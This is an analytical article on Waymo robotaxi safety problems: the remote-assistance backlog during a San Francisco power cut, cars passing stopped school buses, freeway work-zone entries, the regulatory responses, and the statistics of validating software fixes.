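Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune that the blackout did not appear to expose a software failure in the cars. He called the problem an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought the company should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

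Waymo's timeline partly supports him. About 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension, and in the queue example a serious backlog builds up much faster. The company also knew by 3 p.m. that the outage had reached its own buildings. Waymo told the supervisors that the electricity company's forecasts for restoring power had been too optimistic, and that Waymo did not want to cancel trips with passengers on board. But it could have stopped accepting new trips at 3 p.m. without stranding anyone already in a car.

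William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance and argued that the cars would not have caused the jams if they had been allowed to cross without asking for confirmation. The 7,000 successful crossings suggest that the software could usually manage. However, Waymo has not said how many of those crossings involved an assistant, or how often an assistant told a car to wait. If assistants nearly always agreed with the car, the checks added delay for little benefit, but if they often disagreed, removing the checks could lead to crashes.

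Smith has argued for four years that SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, should set a minimum for what counts as a "minimal risk condition", or safe stop. A level 4 system must be able to reach this condition without human help, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over when alerted. In Smith's view, a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not should arguably count as level 3.

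If a pause in a junction did not count as a safe state, a company could not treat an unanswered request as a harmless delay. The software would have to find a safe place to stop before asking, or be able to continue without an answer. The rule would need an exception after a collision, since Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian while leaving its lane. There is much less reason for a car to stay at a dark traffic light when it has not hit anyone.

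Koopman's and Smith's criticisms complement each other. Waymo designed its cars to depend on quick answers from staff but failed to ensure that they would get them. Either better staffing or a better way for the cars to wait would have reduced the harm.

### What Waymo has changed

Waymo has since added an internal alert that detects a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more information, so they send fewer requests. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, said that in such an outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

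Reducing the number of requests is a better remedy than hiring more people to answer them. In the queue example, doubling the staff to 140 would clear the backlog at 30 seconds a request, but the extra 70 people would have little to do on most days. If the 800 cars stopped sending requests about dark signals, the original 70 people could keep up. But the software would then have to handle each junction without the human check that Waymo once wanted in those conditions.

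The company says it has also improved its staffing for major incidents, trained its hotline staff further and set up a way to rank urgent problems. But at the supervisors' hearing on 2 March 2026, its representatives would not say how many people it had added, when capacity would increase, or how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic. They also would not commit to connecting the city's avoid-the-area messages to Waymo's software. California's April rules have since made it compulsory to act on such messages.

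Fixing how Waymo's cars handle dark traffic signals would not prevent other problems that can stop many cars at once. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that cars idling in holiday gridlock on 4 July 2026 ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours. Advice from a remote assistant cannot move a car with a flat battery. Waymo would need to limit how long its cars sit in traffic, or send them to charge before a crowd gathers.

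On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded San Francisco's streets. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that Waymo had reduced its fleet beforehand and suspended service shortly after 11 a.m. The mayor said at least five cars still got stuck. One passenger said staff took half an hour to move a car into the right-hand lane remotely.

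Five days later, Waymo stopped its Bay Area service at 4 a.m., before the next storms arrived and after several days of talks with the mayor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). This is close to what Koopman had recommended. Stopping early works when a storm is forecast, and Waymo loses only the fares. Earthquakes come without such warning, so the company will still need a way to clear hundreds of cars already on the road.

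The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with each company's fleet, along with joint exercises to test them. Waymo told regulators that the blackout raised no safety issues that the commission's current rule-making needed to address. The city has the stronger case, because a fleet twice as large can leave twice as many cars in the road after a single failure, and San Francisco has no authority to regulate the fleet.

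### Moving a car without a steering wheel

San Francisco's firefighters first try to move a stalled robotaxi by directing it with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. The company may then reposition the car remotely or release it to a firefighter, who drives it away.

Driving a Waymo car by hand can be fairly quick if someone at the company answers. In March 2026, a Waymo car got in the way of emergency crews at a mass shooting in Austin. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer got into the car after about 30 seconds. While in contact with Waymo, the officer then took nearly a minute to disengage the driving system and drive the car into a car park. Waymo says the episode lasted less than three minutes.

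In July 2026, a California law, AB 1777, began requiring robotaxi companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Had the rule been in force during the blackout, it would have spared San Francisco's dispatchers most of their time on hold. But it only limits how long a company takes to answer the phone, so a company could comply while its car stayed in the road for half an hour. A limit on how long a car may block an emergency vehicle would address firefighters' concern more directly.

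Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so a firefighter cannot drive it. If the software does not move the car, the next option is remote driving. According to NDTV's *Tesla Admits Remote Human Operators Control Its Self-Driving Cars*, Tesla says this lets the company promptly move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or its own field staff. At 10 mph, a remote driver could move a car 100 metres in about 22 seconds.

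Remote driving requires a working data link, a car whose computer still responds and a free remote driver. A power cut could break the link, and a flat battery could shut down the computer. Cars may also have to wait for a driver. If ten remote drivers each needed three minutes per car, they would take about 19 minutes to move as many cars as Waymo's crews retrieved by hand in the blackout. Once remote driving fails, only a tow truck or other recovery equipment can clear the street, and it has to get through the same traffic.

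Waymo told the commission that vehicles built specially for driverless use bring "unique and difficult-to-identify risks", although it opposed new rules for them as a class. One easily identified risk is that if the manual override California requires only switches off the driving system, it will leave a Cybercab where it stands. The car would also need a brake release that lets a few people push it, or a simple plug-in control that works without the mobile network. Regulators could test either one by disconnecting a car from the network on a closed street and timing how long a fire crew takes to move it.

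## Waymo's software fixes for school buses and freeway work zones

A self-driving car company can correct a fault by sending new software to every car it owns, often within days. Waymo did this after its cars drove past stopped school buses and into freeway work zones. Both kinds of incident happened again after the company had filed a recall. None of the incidents injured anyone, so the dispute is mostly about how to tell whether a fix has worked.

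### A change in the August 2025 release

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has extended its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on its side. Other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses from 2014 to 2023, according to NHTSA figures in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

Waymo explained the school bus fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With this software, a car that had stopped for a school bus could treat itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road. The priority feature had not caused this behaviour before, so testing the feature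 or the new prediction software separately might have missed the fault.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The August release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | A Waymo car drives around a stopped school bus in Atlanta |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an inquiry |
| 5–17 November | Waymo sends a fix to all affected cars |
| 20 November | Austin's school district demands that Waymo stop driving at school-run times |
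| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
| 11 December – 14 January 2026 | Waymo cars pass at least five more buses in Austin |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA announces an inquiry into whether the fix worked |

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the Atlanta incident. The car came from a side street, on the side of the bus where children were getting off. It stopped, then drove across the front of the bus near the children and down the other side, past the stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from a media report. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

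Waymo's own monitoring also flagged a car that passed a bus on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause fairly quickly, in October, while investigating a rise in such cases. But the August release may not have caused every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in the city since May, so at least one may have come before the release.

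### Austin's bus cameras

Austin's school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A contractor's staff review footage of vehicles passing stopped buses and discard doubtful cases. The district's police then decide whether to mail the vehicle's owner a citation. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, says most reports come from Austin because of these cameras. In Atlanta, a violation is reported only if someone witnesses it.

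By 20 November the district had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars. Waymo's recall report links only 12 citations to the fault in the August release, a total not limited to Austin. At least seven of the 19 violations therefore had another cause or did not lead to a citation that Waymo counted, so fixing the August fault would not necessarily have prevented them.

The district also complained that five violations had occurred since 5 November, when Waymo told it that the fix was in place. Waymo was still sending the fix to its fleet until 17 November, so some of the cars involved may not have received it. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

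Four days later, NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked in a follow-up email whether Waymo had stopped driving at those times, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced the recall on 5 December but would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It believed its latest software had already made the cars safe enough.

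The Austin district had recorded 24 violations by mid-January, 19 in about 13 weeks of school and then 5 in roughly the next 5 weeks of school. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had seen "material improvement", but the numbers are too small to confirm that. At the earlier rate, there would have been about 7 violations in the second period, and chance alone would produce 5 or fewer about a quarter of the time. If Waymo had added cars in Austin in the meantime, violations per car fell by more than these totals show.

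### The wrong answer of 12 January

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus, asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals, and drove on when the assistant wrongly answered "No". The signals should have been easy to see. According to the NTSB, it was a clear morning in daylight, and the bus had strobing red lights and two extended stop arms.

The Waymo car, heading in the opposite direction from the bus, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it, and the Waymo car sent its question. Another car passed before the answer arrived, and then the Waymo car and a car behind it drove on. Five of the six vehicles that broke the law at that stop had human drivers.

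The NTSB has not yet explained why the software accepted the answer. One possibility is that it treated the answer as more reliable than its own reading of the scene, which is often reasonable. Let P be the software's estimate, before the answer, that the bus has active signals, and let e be the chance that an assistant answers wrongly. After a "No", the estimate should be

P × e / (P × e + (1 − P) × (1 − e))

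The table assumes that assistants are wrong once in 100 answers.

| Software's estimate before asking | Estimate after a "No" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 70% | 2% |
| 95% | 16% |
| 99% | 50% |

If the software put the odds near even, relying on the assistant's answer was reasonable. If it was 95 percent confident, there was still about a one-in-six chance after that answer that children were crossing or about to cross, and the car should have stayed where it was. Waymo has not published the estimate, but the wording of the question shows that the software had at least identified that possibility.

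The formula also assumes that the software and the assistant make mistakes independently. But the assistant sees the street through the car's cameras, so both could miss a strobing light because it is dark for part of each cycle. Waymo had collected data on the light patterns of Austin's buses in December, presumably because its software had trouble with them.

Waiting for a bus that has no active signals delays the car, which was empty that morning, and the traffic behind it, whereas driving past an active bus could kill a child. A sensible rule would hold the car after a single "Yes" but release it only after a "No" plus further confirmation, such as a second assistant's agreement or a clear view of the stop arms folding back.

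The main remedy in the December recall stopped the software from putting priority vehicles' progress ahead of staying still for a school bus. The recall did not address errors like the one on 12 January, when the car drove on because it had received a wrong answer. NHTSA had already seen that remote assistance might matter. On 3 December, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked Waymo what criteria the software or an assistant used to decide that a car could pass a stopped bus. Waymo's reply was due eight days after the January incident.

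### The inquiry into the remedy

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the company's remedy had worked. The agency wrote that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

This shows that the fix did not end the problem, but it may still have made incidents less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the fix was nearly a year, so even a much lower rate could produce more incidents after the fix. To measure the effect, NHTSA would need to divide the number of incidents in each period by the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered, and separate the incidents caused by the August fault from the rest.

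Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging because the period includes several months of school, even excluding the summer holiday. The lack of citations is strong evidence in Austin, where every bus has cameras, but weaker evidence in cities that depend on witnesses to report violations.

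Whether Waymo's cars were ever worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses is disputed. Waymo's safety board considered how often people pass school buses before it decided on the recall. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. The Austin school district's police had issued more than 7,000 citations by January, including 24 to Waymo, or about one in 290. Waymo's cars did as well as other drivers if they made up one in 290 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, but ten times worse, as Koopman estimates, if they made up only one in 2,900.

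NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each car had encountered. Waymo has said publicly only that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the school district's police, compared Waymo with human drivers. He said about 98 percent of the people who received a citation in the first half of the school year did not receive a second. The comparison is unfair in one way, because Waymo's fleet meets far more buses than any one driver does. But a fleet that shares its software should improve faster than human drivers, since one correction reaches every car.

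### Between the cones

Waymo opened freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix on 12 November 2025. According to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, a Waymo engineering director warned in advance that collisions are more severe at freeway speeds and that construction and police activity can look different on freeways. The incidents of the following year involved both construction and police activity.

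| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April 2026 | Waymo cars drive past ramp closure signs into Phoenix work zones six times |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area by driving between cones |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving for the second time in a month |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16–29 June | New software reaches all driverless cars, and freeway driving starts to resume on 25 June |
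| 5 November | Three cars enter a closed work zone on Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco |
| 11 November | California bars driverless Waymo cars from its freeways, and Waymo stops freeway rides everywhere |

Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News that during a ride in May his car sped up with construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). He said police chased the car before it left the freeway for a residential street.

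Waymo gave two causes, which could act separately or together. The software sometimes failed to recognise a work zone, and it sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. For example, a car avoiding a slow lorry might treat the space behind a row of cones as safe. The school bus fault came from a particular release, but this recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the weakness was probably there when Waymo opened its freeway service.

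In the 17 June version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described the remedy only as better performance around work zones and some new procedures. It gave more detail in the 2 July version. The new software recognises work zones better, ranks them above other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also improved its use of information about planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that enters a zone.

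Several of these measures depend on the car detecting that it may be in a work zone. If detection fails, the car enters at full speed. According to the report, the improved response to emergency vehicles also applies when the car detects that it may be in a work zone, which might explain the incident of 6 November. The patrol cars were running a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. An officer swerved in front of the Waymo car to force it to slow down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). If there was no work zone there, the June improvement may never have applied.

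Information about planned closures is a better backup because it doesn't depend on the car's sensors. It would have been most useful in Phoenix, where the work was planned in advance. It doesn't help when a crew closes a lane without telling anyone, or when the police stop traffic after a crash.

Waymo kept expanding after the recall. It extended its California service area in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, and opened freeway rides in Austin in September.

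### California's narrower order

In its order of 11 November, California's DMV added a freeway ban to Waymo's permit but did not restrict its service on ordinary streets. The DMV was using its new power under the April 2026 rules to restrict a company's fleet, hours or territory without suspending its whole permit.

The DMV called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety", saying its cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin on the same day, although the DMV has no authority there (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo still tests on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

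A regulator that can only suspend an entire service has a strong reason to wait for a more serious incident before acting. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, and a full suspension in California would have left many customers without rides because of a fault that affects only freeways. The DMV issued the narrower order within a week of the Burlingame incident.

Texas took no comparable action over the school buses. Koopman notes that a person with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence, while Waymo faced no discernible penalty from state regulators. He suggests a points system that would force a company to stop driving in certain conditions after repeated violations. A regulator with California's power to limit hours could achieve the same result by imposing the restriction during school runs that Austin requested and Waymo refused.

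Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before the ban ends. The DMV has not announced how many encounters that would take or how many failures it would accept. Waymo presumably thought in June that its fix was good enough, so the DMV will need a stricter standard than the company's own judgment.

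### Testing a fix

Engineers can begin with replay, in which they feed the new software the sensor recordings from the original incidents and check that it now makes the right decision. Replay uses real data and costs little, but it becomes unreliable once the new software behaves differently from the recorded car. If the recorded car drove on after three seconds and the new software keeps it stopped, the rest of the recording shows the street from positions the car would not have reached.

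Simulation avoids this by calculating what the car's sensors would detect after each decision and how other road users would react. Engineers can move the bus, dim the light or put a child behind a parked van, and run thousands of variations. The results depend on how accurately the simulation models sensors and people, and on which situations the engineers include. For example, a simulation in which the remote assistant always answers correctly would not have revealed the problem of 12 January.

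Road trials are the most realistic tests and the slowest. They typically start on a closed site, continue on public roads with a trained person behind the wheel, and end with a gradual release to the fleet. In early December 2025, Austin's school district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses of different makes, and Waymo worked there with two cars for four hours. The district said Waymo cars committed two or three more violations afterwards. Waymo described the session as data collection, so it may not have tested whether the fix worked.

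Waymo's recall report says only that the company released the school bus fix after "successful validation". It does not give the number of encounters with school buses, so outsiders cannot tell how much that validation proved.

If a car fails at a fraction p of the buses it meets, the chance that it meets n buses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, which is approximately

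p = 3/n

After 300 encounters without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1 percent. If the fleet met 2,000 stopped buses a week, a 1 percent failure rate would mean 20 illegal passes a week. Austin and Atlanta together recorded fewer than 40 illegal passes between May 2025 and January 2026. Completing 300 encounters without a failure therefore would not rule out a rate far higher than the one that led to the recall.

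The faulty software would probably have passed the same test. If it failed at one bus in 2,000, it would get through 300 encounters without a failure 86 percent of the time. Engineers would need about 6,000 encounters without a failure to show that a new version fails less often than that.

The formula also requires the encounters to be independent, and the freeway incidents were not. Waymo and the DMV reported 16 entries into work zones on only four days. Cars with the same software tend to misread the same cones, so after one car has entered a zone, the next is much more likely to enter it too. By the same reasoning, 300 successful stops for seven buses in one parking lot are much weaker evidence than 300 stops for different buses on different streets.

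The four months without an incident after freeway driving resumed were weak evidence that the fix had worked. Driving resumed on 25 June, and 133 days passed before the incident near Burlingame. Before the cars had any fix, 150 days passed between the opening of the freeway service and the first incident in Waymo's recall report. The fleet was probably driving more in the later period, so the comparison doesn't prove that the fix was useless.

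Only the fleet encounters enough school buses and work zones to measure how often a rare failure occurs. At 2,000 buses a week, it would need three weeks to encounter 6,000. A gradual release is therefore part of the test. The company also needs a way to count failures that does not depend on the software it is testing, because a car that does not recognise a school bus will not record that it passed one. Austin's cameras recorded such passes independently of the cars' software.

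### A good crash record and a recurring fault

Waymo's crash record is much better than these incidents might suggest. In late 2025, the company reported 91 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that its cars are safer. By November 2026, Waymo claimed 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries.

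The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles nevertheless tripled in 2025, because the company put more cars on the road.

Waymo also uses a peer-reviewed model to estimate what an attentive human driver would have done in a particular crash. On 23 January 2026, one of its cars hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, while the human driver in its model would have hit her at about 14 mph. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so by Waymo's figures the car had less than a fifth of the energy it would have had at 14 mph.

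That result is impressive, but it concerns how fast the car reacted, while NHTSA is investigating how the car was meant to behave near a school at drop-off time. A careful driver might have been going slower than 17 mph before the child appeared.

None of the known school bus or freeway work zone incidents led to a collision, so they do not appear in the crash figures. Even if they did, the figures might barely change. If human drivers had 4 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo had 82 percent fewer, then at two million miles a week, human drivers would have 416 a year and Waymo about 75. If Waymo's cars also hit one child at a school bus every year, its total would rise to 76, and the reduction would still round to 82 percent.

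Crash statistics also describe software that a company may since have replaced. Koopman points out that if the school bus failures were new in the autumn of 2025, the miles driven before then could not have predicted them. Waymo's recall report confirms that at least one cause was new. The freeway service has a similar gap, because Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles before it offered the public freeway rides.

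One reader of Koopman's article asked whether a few rare weaknesses are worth accepting if robotaxis prevent many more injuries elsewhere. The question is serious for the restriction that Austin requested, which would have taken Waymo's cars off the road for more than eight hours every school day, including both rush hours. If people had made those trips with human drivers, and Waymo's figure of 82 percent is right, the same miles would have produced more than five times as many injury crashes.

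But Waymo had less disruptive options than stopping altogether. Koopman suggests that it could have put safety drivers in its cars or used school bus tracking apps to avoid the buses. A robotaxi that takes a parallel street at 7:55 a.m. arrives a minute or two late and keeps nearly all of the safety benefit.
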